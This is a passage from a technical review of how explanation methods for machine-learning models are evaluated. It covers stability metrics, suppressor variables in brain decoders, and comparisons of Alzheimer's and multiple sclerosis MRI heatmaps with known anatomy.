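Another common substitute is stability, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input or the sample changes slightly. Stability is useful to banks because they must document their models for regulators and can't easily defend explanations that change from one run to the next.

Uddin and Aziz ranked the features by importance in each of 30 random samples of 200 payments and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.99 for XGBoost, 0.50 for the LSTM and 1.00 for the graph neural network. Uddin and Aziz consider a value above 0.7 good enough for regulatory documents.

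If a method listed the amount, the hour and the country, in that order, for every payment and every model, it would have a perfect W of 1 but give the bank no information about any model. Low stability can be a useful warning, especially when the same method gives different reasons for the same payment in two runs. But if a model uses different rules above €500, its explanations for payments of €499 and €501 should differ.

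In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, LIME's explanations changed much less than Kernel SHAP's when the researchers altered the inputs slightly. Among models with F1-scores (a measure of accuracy) between 90 and 95 per cent, the average change was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for Kernel SHAP. Despite this stability, LIME had the lowest average faithfulness of the three methods on correctly classified samples, at every level of model performance.

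Ralinirina and colleagues accidentally came close to testing a constant explanation. Their most stable combination, SHAP with XGBoost, scored 0.978 out of 1. For some records, SHAP had given every feature an attribution of exactly zero, which made the stability formula impossible to calculate. The researchers added a tiny number to each attribution, which made all 83 features equally important in those explanations. Any two such explanations are identical, so the formula counts them as perfectly stable.

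## Brain-decoding features that help a prediction but carry no signal

In brain decoding, neuroscientists use machine learning to infer from a brain recording what a person is seeing, doing or intending. Many decoders are linear models, such as logistic regression, which give each sensor a fixed weight that anyone can read. Researchers often plot these weights on a picture of the brain and take the large ones to show where the brain handles the task.

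Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that even the best possible decoder's weights can give a wrong map of where the signal is. The decoder can give a large weight to a sensor that records nothing about the task and a small weight to one that records the signal. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

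### Weights and patterns

Suppose sensor 1 records a brain signal that differs between two tasks, plus noise from the heartbeat, while sensor 2 records only the same noise. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the sensors read 3 and 2, and subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal. The best weights are therefore 1 for sensor 1 and −1 for sensor 2. These weights are equal in size, although sensor 2 alone predicts the task no better than chance.

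Sensor 2 is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

The decoder uses the weights to combine the sensors and extract the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and contrast it with the pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. They compute the pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix, a table of how the sensors' readings vary together. If the signal and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, sensor 1 has a variance of 2 and sensor 2 has a variance of 1. Their covariance is 1 because they share the noise.

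| | Covariance with sensor 1 | Covariance with sensor 2 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 |
| Sensor 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 |

The pattern (1, 0) correctly places the signal in sensor 1 only, because each entry is a sensor's covariance with the decoder's output and sensor 2's covariance is zero.

A sensor with no signal can even get the larger weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, the average reading of sensor 1 is 1.5 for one task and −1.5 for the other, while sensor 2 averages zero for both. The sensors share some noise that is much weaker in sensor 2, so the decoder has to magnify sensor 2's reading to cancel the noise in sensor 1. The best decoder gives sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1. Its output correlates with the task at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for sensor 1 alone and 0.04 for sensor 2 alone.

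A point in time can also help a decoder without carrying signal. A decoder that detects the brain's response to a picture may subtract the activity recorded just before the picture appeared. A reader could then wrongly conclude from its weights that the brain responded in advance.

Weights and patterns agree only if the sensors are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings. Forcing most of the weights to zero doesn't solve the problem either, because the decoder may need the suppressor to predict well.

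The danger may be smaller when the signal is strong. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) used recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting epilepsy patient's brain. They invented two experimental conditions, added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes in one condition, and trained two kinds of linear decoder. Electrodes without the signal ranked high mainly when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. This makes sense, because a decoder gains little from cancelling noise when the signal is much stronger. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, but these appeared when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concede that researchers can't easily tell which situation applies to their own data.

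### A benchmark with a known signal

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) extends the two-sensor example to 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal that distinguishes the two classes appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor that varies at random and is unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covers the whole image. The right half contains no information about the class, so the benchmark counts any attribution there as an error.

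The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. They trained linear classifiers and explained them with more than a dozen methods. They scored the explanation maps mainly by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a random map and 1 for a map that ranks every pixel with signal above every pixel without it.

At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, but LIME still scored only about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure how much worse the model predicts. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The pattern scored close to perfect, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend it to neural networks. In one randomly chosen dataset, LRP gave the corner with only the distractor more importance than the corner with only the signal.

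Like the planted frauds, this benchmark tests whether a method finds the signal, not whether it describes the classifier. The classifier needs the upper right corner to cancel the distractor, so an explanation that correctly reports this loses points. The right answer is also the same for every image, which favours methods that ignore the image. The maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for individual images barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map.

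### What each method gives the suppressor

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the attributions that common methods give to a suppressor in a two-feature problem with correlated noise. The table shows the same calculations for the two-sensor example, with readings of 3 and 2 and normally distributed signal and noise.

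| Method | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the weights) | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero | 3 | −2 |
| Marginal SHAP | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Removal test (rise in mean squared error) | 2 | 1 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the weights, so LIME also assigns importance to sensor 2. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest input change that would alter the decision, also include sensor 2. The smallest change that brings the output from 1 to 0 lowers sensor 1 by 0.5 and raises sensor 2 by 0.5.

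(The printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct attribution is the weight times the distance from the baseline, and it is also non-zero for the suppressor unless the reading equals the baseline.)

Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation between the sensors but still gives sensor 2 some credit. Sensor 2 alone provides no information about the signal, but once we know that sensor 1 reads 3, our estimate of the signal depends heavily on whether the noise was 2 or 0.

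Removal tests can't detect the problem because they also rate the suppressor as important. Without sensor 2, the output is the signal plus the noise, and the predictions get worse. An explanation that ranks sensor 2 highly will therefore pass as faithful, and it is faithful in the sense that the model needs sensor 2.

The methods that gave the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero all use the correlations in the data. One of them, FIRM, measures how much the model's average output varies with a single feature. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem. They expect that real suppressors often carry a little signal, and they acknowledge that the correct attribution is then unclear.

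### PatternLocal

The original pattern works only for linear models and gives one map for a whole dataset. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted it to single predictions by non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the linear model that LIME or a similar method fits around the input. It then calculates each feature's covariance with the linear model's output across training examples, giving the most weight to those closest to the input. These covariances, suitably scaled, replace the linear model's coefficients as the attributions.

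One of their examples has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. At s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 0.5, the local weights are proportional to (2, 1, −1), so LIME assigns importance to the suppressor x₃. PatternLocal changes the attributions to (2, 1, 0).

However, the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood around the input, the three features vary almost independently, so PatternLocal's attributions approach LIME's. The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough for a linear model to fit but large enough for the correlations to be detectable.

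Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, which has 40,000 artificial images per task, with Tetris-like shapes hidden in noise. In one task, the class depended on which shape was present. In another, it depended on whether two shapes had the same sign. In a third, the shapes moved and rotated. The noise was either independent across pixels or smooth, and smooth noise turns background pixels into suppressors.

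PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on the second and third tasks. In a separate test on the second task, the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise. Every method except PatternLocal got worse, which is good evidence that PatternLocal removes suppressors.

PatternLocal's advantage on real data is less certain. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings against known answers, which nobody has for real data. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one and several other methods had none. When the shapes moved through smooth noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well as PatternLocal or better, although they don't use the model at all. On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal led on one of two measures, and only when the researchers counted just the highest-scoring regions.

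### Explaining the model or the data

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that researchers should define a correct explanation mathematically before designing methods to produce one. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a non-zero attribution only to features that are statistically related to the target. A feature can be related to the target and still be unimportant. But anyone with the data can test whether a method meets the requirement, and most popular methods don't.

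They argue that people already assume this property when they use explanations to find disease markers, choose treatments or check a model against expert knowledge. They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In the two-sensor example, a stronger heartbeat raises both readings equally and leaves the output unchanged.

But if somebody unplugs sensor 2, the output changes, because the decoder can no longer remove the noise. This supports the opposing view, that an explanation should report whatever the model's output depends on. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends this for most uses of explanations, along with the rule that a feature the model ignores must get no credit. In one of its examples, a linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to body mass index, which is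 correlated with those features, even though the model never received it.

The pattern can also mislead. Suppose a third sensor records the signal plus some noise of its own. The first two sensors already recover the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1, 0), but the pattern is (1, 0, 1). The pattern correctly shows which sensors contain the signal, but it misdescribes the decoder, which uses the second sensor and ignores the third.

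| Sensor | Records the signal | Decoder depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

The two sides therefore want answers to different questions, which Haufe and colleagues largely accept. They write that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, a doctor worried about misleading features and a regulator checking for discrimination need different explanations, and that no current method can serve all three.

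Marginal and conditional Shapley values both give credit to sensor 2, so choosing between them doesn't settle the matter. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute between researchers who recommend marginal values for almost every purpose and others who prefer conditional values for managing financial risk.

The statistical association property also has a weakness that its supporters admit. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that some features matter only in combination, like the billing and delivery countries in a model that flags payments where the two differ. A strict reading of the property could forbid an explanation from crediting either country. It could also forbid crediting either of the two shapes in the second XAI-TRIS task, even though the benchmark counts those shapes as the correct answer.

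(The example that Martin and Haufe print for this point is mistaken. They multiply two variables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, but a 1 in either variable makes a product of 1 more likely. With values of −1 and 1, the example would work.)

Their own solution requires knowledge of causes. They imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood sugar test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise blood sugar, but the size of one breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. A reading of 150 after 20 grams of carbohydrates makes diabetes almost certain. After 100 grams, the same reading makes the probability only a little over half, because the breakfast explains much of the sugar. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look as if it protects against diabetes.

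Their method, cc-Shapley, gives breakfast a score of zero while using information about breakfast to assess the blood sugar reading. This requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and researchers seldom have one. The method must also fit two models for every feature with every combination of the other features, which is impractical for a payment table with hundreds of columns.

### What a clinician and a fraud analyst need

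Wilming and colleagues give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. If the normal level is 40 in women and 50 in men, and the disease adds 10, a reading of 50 means that a woman is ill but a man is healthy. An accurate model therefore has to use sex, and most explanation methods will report sex as important.

A clinician who sees that the explanation includes sex may wrongly conclude that women are at greater risk. If she knows that the disease affects both sexes equally, she may instead reject an accurate model. Leaving sex out of the explanation prevents both errors, but then she can't see why the model gave different diagnoses to two patients with the same reading.

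A clinician should ignore suppressors when looking for the cause of the disease or deciding where to operate, but she needs to know about them to judge whether the model will work at her hospital. A suppressor can make a model fail even though it carries no signal. For instance, if a new amplifier doubles the readings of sensor 2, the decoder subtracts twice the noise and outputs the signal minus the noise.

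A fraud analyst usually needs to see the suppressor together with the feature it corrects. Suppose fraud is equally common among high and low spenders, and a model adds 0.10 to the score for every €100 by which a payment exceeds the customer's usual amount. A customer who normally pays €850 now pays €900. If payments and usual amounts both average €300, marginal SHAP gives +0.60 to the payment and −0.55 to the usual amount.

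The second number means that €900 is normal for this customer, but an analyst might misread it as evidence that big spenders are honest. If the explanation left out the usual amount, she would see only a suspiciously large payment and might decline it. A single bar for the difference between the two amounts, with an attribution of +0.05, would be clearer than either version.

The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to race, it may be penalising applicants for their race, or it may be removing the effect of race from another feature, such as a biased test score. Haufe and colleagues note that you can't tell which from an attribution.

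Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that the model depends on and that are related to the target. In the three-sensor example, this would leave sensor 1. That suits a researcher looking for disease markers, but a fraud analyst would no longer see the usual transaction amount. Reporting whether each feature meets each condition would keep that information and mark likely suppressors, though features that matter only in combination would look the same as suppressors.

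### Why experts misjudge these explanations

Experts usually judge an explanation by whether the highlighted features are related to the disease or the fraud, not by whether the model uses them. When the model uses a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions despite being unrelated to the outcome, experts will therefore think a faithful explanation looks wrong and may accept one that leaves the suppressor out.

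Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that detects epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A faithful heatmap highlights both regions. A neurologist who knows that the second region is healthy may reject the heatmap, the model or both. She would probably prefer a heatmap that showed only the seizure region, even though it would omit the region the model uses to remove noise.

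An analyst can't tell a harmless suppressor from a shortcut by looking at a heatmap. *Feature salience* (2026) illustrates the difference with watermarks on photographs. If the watermark appears mostly on pictures of one class, a model can use it as a shortcut and will fail on pictures without it. If it appears equally often in both classes but covers part of the object, a good model may use it to infer what lies underneath. A heatmap can highlight the watermark in either case.

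Counting how often a feature appears in each class can help, as it did when Ribeiro and colleagues found that the word "Posting" appeared almost only in posts about atheism. If the watermark is more common in one class, the count supports the suspicion of a shortcut, but if it is equally common in both, it isn't a shortcut by itself. A relation between a brain region and the diagnosis is harder to interpret, because it could come from the disease or from something like a difference between scanners. Deciding between these requires knowing how the data arose.

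Experts may also come to believe a wrong explanation. Because a suppressor cancels noise in the same way for every patient, a method may highlight it repeatedly, and removing it makes the predictions worse each time. Haufe and colleagues warn that people may therefore conclude that the suppressor carries information about the disease, and then judge later explanations by that belief.

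## Alzheimer's heatmaps compared with known anatomy

Alzheimer's disease damages some parts of the brain earlier and more severely than others, in a pattern neurologists have studied for decades. Researchers who train a network to recognise the disease on MRI scans can therefore compare its heatmaps with known anatomy, even though they don't know what the network uses. They usually check whether the heatmap highlights the hippocampus and nearby parts of the medial (inner) temporal lobe.

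Early studies compared the heatmaps with known anatomy by eye. Later studies added up the attributions in each brain region or calculated the heatmap's overlap with a map compiled from published research. These numbers are more precise, but they still measure plausibility and are evidence about faithfulness only under certain conditions.

### Counting relevance by region

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research collection from the United States and Canada. They used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people. The network correctly classified 88 per cent of the test scans, which came from people whose scans were not used in training.

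Böhle and colleagues explained the network's decisions with LRP and with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. LRP showed much more relevance in patients than in healthy people, while guided backpropagation showed similar amounts in both. Böhle and colleagues consider this a strength of LRP, but much of the contrast arises because LRP distributes the network's score for Alzheimer's across the heatmap. If a patient scores 0.9 and a healthy person 0.1, the patient's heatmap contains nine times as much relevance, wherever LRP puts it.

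The researchers then used a brain atlas, which assigns each voxel to a named region, to calculate three measures. The sum is the total relevance in a region. The density is the sum divided by the region's size. The gain is the sum divided by the average sum for healthy people in the same region. With invented numbers, each measure can put a different region first:

| Region | Voxels | Sum in a patient | Average sum in healthy people | Density | Gain |
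|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 400,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| Hippocampus | 8,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.005 | 4 |
| Transverse temporal gyrus | 3,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.002 | 6 |

In the study, the sum mostly reflected the size of the region. The regions with the highest gain included the hippocampus and the amygdala, which Alzheimer's typically damages, but also the transverse temporal gyrus and the planum temporale, which mainly process sound and are not on the researchers' list of regions with known damage. The study still reports the result as agreement with the literature, because all four regions are in the temporal lobe. The list also includes frontal and parietal areas, so high gain would have been surprising in few parts of the cortex.

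Another of their tests was harder to pass because a method that drew the same heatmap for every patient would fail it. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more LRP relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). Guided backpropagation showed no such relation (0.10). However, patients with a small hippocampus may also have more advanced disease and higher scores, in which case LRP would give them more relevance everywhere. Dividing the hippocampus's relevance by the patient's total relevance would rule this out.

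The correlation weakened to −0.36 when the researchers changed a setting so that LRP gave more weight to evidence against the disease. They saw this as support for their original setting. But if researchers choose a setting because its heatmaps match the anatomy, the match is no longer independent evidence that the heatmaps are right.

Böhle and colleagues list the lack of a ground truth as the first limitation of their study. They also warn that a heatmap shows only which areas count as evidence for one particular network, and that these areas may have nothing to do with the disease if the network is badly trained.

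### Lesions that experts can outline

Multiple sclerosis allows a more exact comparison, because it leaves lesions that show up as bright spots on a common type of MRI scan. In *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019) trained a network first on ADNI scans and then on scans of 76 patients and 71 healthy people. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people, was 87 per cent. Software outlined each person's lesions, and two experienced raters corrected the outlines.

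On average, 5.15 per cent of the positive LRP relevance fell inside the lesions, over twelve times what an even spread would give, since lesions covered 0.41 per cent of the training data. For patients alone the share was 9.71 per cent, so about 90 per cent of the relevance lay outside the lesions. This could be correct, since the disease also affects tissue that looks normal, but nobody knows what share should fall inside the lesions.

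A share above 0.41 per cent doesn't prove that the heatmaps followed individual lesions either. Relevance was concentrated around the rear of the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, where these lesions are common. It also appeared there, more weakly, in healthy people. Lesions away from the ventricles often got no relevance or negative relevance. A heatmap that highlighted the same area in everyone would therefore score higher than an even spread. Scoring each patient's heatmap against another patient's lesions would show how much of the overlap comes from this typical location.

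Two other comparisons give better evidence. An untrained network's heatmaps showed only scattered voxels with tiny values, so the clusters in the trained network's heatmaps came from what it had learned. The researchers also filled in the lesions with the average brightness of nearby normal-looking tissue and retrained the network. Balanced accuracy fell to 70 per cent and relevance moved away from areas where lesions are common, so lesions had evidently helped the original network.

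The area under the curve fell only from 0.96 to 0.91, so the scans must have contained much other information. Some of it may have been subtler damage or signs of age, since the patients were on average five years older than the healthy group. The model may also have used the painted patches to tell who was ill. Eitel and colleagues instead matched the newly highlighted regions, one by one, to published findings about multiple sclerosis.

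### A reference map from 77 studies

*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease* (Wang et al., 2023) uses a published map of the damage as its reference instead of a list of regions. The map comes from a meta-analysis of 77 studies that compared grey matter in patients and healthy people voxel by voxel. The meta-analysis was independent of ADNI, which supplied the scans for the networks.

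Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025) summarise the work in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*. The 77 studies reported 773 affected locations. The researchers trained five kinds of network on scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy people, and the best reached 87 per cent accuracy. They explained it with LRP, Integrated Gradients and guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM's coarse map with the fine detail of guided backpropagation.

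They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of voxels highlighted in both maps, divided by the sum of the voxels highlighted in each. If the heatmap and the reference each highlight 1,000 voxels and share 550, the coefficient is 2 × 550 ÷ 2,000 = 0.55.

| Heatmap | Best Dice overlap with the reference |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 |
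| LRP | 0.50 |
| Patterns of a linear classifier | 0.36 |

The reference map summarises where patients differ from healthy people on average, not what these networks use, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling it the ground truth. They also go too far in suggesting that deep networks learn more meaningful features than linear models. Their comparison with the linear classifier changes both the model and the explanation method, so we can't tell which one raised the score.

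A Dice score also means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance. Two random maps have an expected score of about 0.1 if each covers a tenth of the brain, and 0.5 if each covers half. The table gives only the best heatmap score the researchers measured for each method, which makes even a poor heatmap look better than it is.

### What an untrained network scores

Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, repeated this kind of comparison with the controls it needed. They trained networks on scans of 854 people with dementia and 854 healthy people matched for age, sex and scanning site. They then built a reference map from 124 articles and correlated it, voxel by voxel, with the average LRP heatmap of correctly classified patients.

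They then made heatmaps in three ways that should reveal nothing about dementia, using a network trained to tell men from women, an untrained network with random weights, and the dementia network with noise in place of the scans. They also ran a removal test, replacing a small cube around the most relevant voxel with noise, 20 times over, and recording the average fall in the dementia network's output from its starting value of 0.89.

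| Source of the heatmap | Correlation with the reference | Average fall in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex network | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Untrained network | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Dementia network with noise images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

Heatmaps from an untrained network have a correlation of 0.40 with the known anatomy of dementia, which would sound encouraging in a study without controls. Leonardsen and colleagues expected these heatmaps to follow the brightness of the scan, and so to reflect the brain's shape. The two maps may also correlate partly because both are empty outside the brain. The evidence that the trained network's heatmap contains something specific to dementia is therefore the gap between its correlation of 0.64 and the baseline of about 0.4.

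The removal test separates the heatmaps much more clearly. Leonardsen and colleagues call it somewhat circular, because the regions important to a model are naturally the ones that drive its predictions. That would be a problem if they wanted to prove that these regions matter in dementia, but a faithfulness test is meant to check whether the heatmap has found the regions that drive the predictions. Unnatural inputs are also less of a concern than usual, because the network had seen similar boxes of noise in training.

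### The same network trained ten times

The studies by Böhle and by Wang and their colleagues each explained a single best network, but training starts from random weights, so a second run produces a different network. In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained almost the same network as Böhle and colleagues ten times on the same 969 scans. Balanced accuracy ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. The average heatmaps from guided backpropagation seemed to highlight the hippocampus in some runs but not in others.

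For each pair of runs, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked regions were the same. The table shows the average percentages for the three atlas measures.

| Method | Sum | Density | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Input × Gradient | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |

(Occlusion blanks out one block of the scan at a time and records the change in the output.)

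These averages seem to include each run's perfect agreement with itself. All twelve are multiples of 0.2, which is what averaging a full ten-by-ten grid would produce. Averaging only the 45 distinct pairs would mostly give other values. Without the self-comparisons, agreement on gain falls to about 76 per cent for LRP and 40 per cent for Input × Gradient.

Region size alone could produce the near-perfect agreement on the sum, because a heatmap that gave every voxel the same relevance would rank regions by size in every run. On gain, which corrects for what the heatmaps show in healthy people, two LRP runs typically disagree about two or three of the top ten regions, and Böhle and colleagues' ranking came from one run.

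Eitel and Ritter prefer methods whose heatmaps stay the same across networks, but faithful heatmaps should differ if the ten networks learned to use different regions. This is quite possible in Alzheimer's, because many regions shrink together and a network can classify scans using only some of them. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) used a different technique, in which software learns a mask that makes the network misclassify scans it had classified correctly. The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) reports that retraining changed these maps too, although the network's performance stayed the same. At least some of the maps must therefore have differed from the anatomical reference in different ways.

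### From overlap to correctness

If Alzheimer's shrinks three regions of equal size, a network may rely on only one of them because the other two add little information beyond the first. A faithful heatmap would then highlight only that region, and its Dice overlap with a reference map of all three would be 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.5. An unfaithful heatmap that highlighted all three would score a perfect 1. The reference also leaves out suppressors, because the studies behind it tested each voxel separately, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted a suppressor would score lower.

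A method that ignored the network and highlighted the hippocampus in every scan would look right for a good Alzheimer's classifier, a bad one, and a classifier that tells men from women. Agreement with the anatomy is therefore informative only to the extent that wrong heatmaps would not agree with it. Suppose a heatmap is equally likely to be right or wrong, and 80 per cent of right heatmaps highlight the hippocampus. If 70 per cent of wrong ones do too, a highlighted hippocampus raises the probability that the heatmap is right from 50 to only 53 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.5). If just 10 per cent of wrong ones do, the probability rises to 89 per cent (0.8 ÷ 0.9).

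A faithful heatmap that highlights the right regions doesn't guarantee a sound model. In *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, by Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the patients in the training data were five years older on average than the healthy people, and fewer of them were women. The heatmaps highlighted the ventricles, among other regions. Ventricles grow with ordinary ageing as well as with Alzheimer's, so a network that relied partly on signs of age would produce a similar heatmap. The researchers acknowledge this. A network can also be right for the wrong reasons by relying on misleading traces of image processing, the subject of *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*.

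Researchers also tend to treat agreement and disagreement with known anatomy differently. Leonardsen and colleagues were surprised that the hippocampus was not among the top regions in their study. They suggest that the network detects shrinkage from the gaps around a structure, and that LRP can't pinpoint relevance because the network's filters cover more than the structure itself. They may well be right. But if researchers take a highlighted hippocampus as confirming the method and give a technical explanation for a missing one, checking for the hippocampus no longer tests the method.

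Rejecting every heatmap that disagrees with the literature would prevent discoveries. Böhle and colleagues hoped that deep networks would find signs of disease that experts had not thought to measure. A heatmap that showed such a sign would score worse on an anatomical comparison than one that highlighted only known signs. Leonardsen and colleagues say it is complicated to balance checking against existing knowledge with allowing for new discoveries. They could not tell whether small details in their heatmaps were real features of a patient's disease or noise.

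### Why researchers still compare with anatomy

One strength of the comparison is that the networks learned only from scans and diagnoses, with no labels showing where the hippocampus is. The reference in Wang and colleagues' study also came from scans of different people, so the two maps could not agree just because they shared random quirks. And because the reference draws on 77 studies, it is much harder to adjust to fit the heatmap than a list of regions that a researcher draws up after seeing it.

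Comparing heatmaps with known anatomy can catch gross failures, even if it can't confirm the details. Brain shrinkage is the best-documented sign of Alzheimer's on these scans, so a good classifier probably uses it somewhere. If a heatmap concentrated on the neck or the edge of the image, either the network or the heatmap method would need investigating.

Martin, Zhao and colleagues argue that heatmaps deserve more trust when several methods and several kinds of network agree. They compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. On slices that run from ear to ear, the areas LIME marked as most relevant for the two networks overlapped with a Dice coefficient of 0.67. Each map kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels, so chance alone would give about 0.1. On slices that run from front to back, the two networks' maps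 overlapped little or not at all for any method.

Agreement between methods or studies is stronger evidence when they are independent. Gradient-based methods share most of their calculations, so several of them can make the same mistake. Studies can also share data. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that studies using LRP and guided backpropagation consistently found the hippocampus important, but the two such studies it lists for Alzheimer's both used 344 participants from ADNI.

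### Controls that would make a match informative

The most basic control is an untrained network, explained with the same method and settings. Leonardsen and colleagues added a stricter control, a network trained on the same brains to predict sex, which has learned real anatomy. A network trained to predict age would be stricter still, since ageing and dementia affect many of the same regions. Leonardsen and colleagues built their dementia model from a network that had already learned to estimate age, so heatmaps from that earlier network would show how much of the 0.64 was present before the dementia training.

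Researchers could also shuffle the diagnoses, train a network on the shuffled labels and produce heatmaps for it. Such a network can memorise its training scans but can't learn what distinguishes patients. If its heatmaps still matched the reference, the match would have to come from the explanation method or from the shape of the brain.

Researchers could catch a method that always highlights the hippocampus by blanking out the hippocampus in every scan and training a new network, much as Böhle and colleagues suggested doing with regions that seem important. The new network can't use the blanked-out tissue, so a faithful heatmap should show little difference there between patients and healthy people. It might still highlight the border, where the shape of the surrounding tissue reveals some of what is missing.

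All of these comparisons need a rule for which voxels count as highlighted, chosen before anyone sees the scores. They also need several training runs of each network, so that the gap between the dementia network and its controls can be compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Even then, they would test only average heatmaps. A neurologist would see the heatmap of one patient, whose pattern of damage may differ from the average, and Martin, Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has a good way to validate a single patient's heatmap.

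## Mental-state decoding where faithful explanations fit the literature less well

A heatmap can match known anatomy without showing what the network used, so it helps to test the same maps for both. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) did this with networks trained to infer what a person was doing, seeing or feeling from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The explanation methods that best identified the voxels the networks relied on produced maps that matched the published evidence less closely.

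The researchers used three datasets and tested the networks on people whose scans had not been part of the training.

| Dataset | People | States to distinguish | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | Heat on the arm, memory of a break-up | 89.3% | 50% |
| Movement | 44 | Left hand, right hand, left foot, right foot, tongue | 96.2% | 20% |
| Working memory | 44 | Pictures of bodies, faces, places, tools | 77.8% | 25% |

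Each input was a map of how strongly every voxel responded during one trial. The decoders were small networks with three or four convolutional layers, and the researchers trained ten for each dataset from different random starts.

They compared nine explanation methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLift and DeepLift SHAP. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back to the voxels. DeepLift SHAP averages the results over 50 references drawn from the data.

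### Scoring faithfulness and agreement

Thomas and colleagues measured faithfulness with a removal test. They set a growing share of the brain's voxels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked and stopping at half, and recorded the share at which the network's accuracy first fell to chance. That share should be smaller for a more faithful ranking.

To measure agreement with other evidence, the researchers compared the heatmaps with two references. One was a general linear model of the same scans, the standard analysis, which tests each voxel separately for a difference between one state and the others. The other came from NeuroQuery, software that uses 13,459 publications to predict a brain map from a phrase such as "face perception". NeuroQuery could not reliably separate left from right movements, so they combined the two sides.

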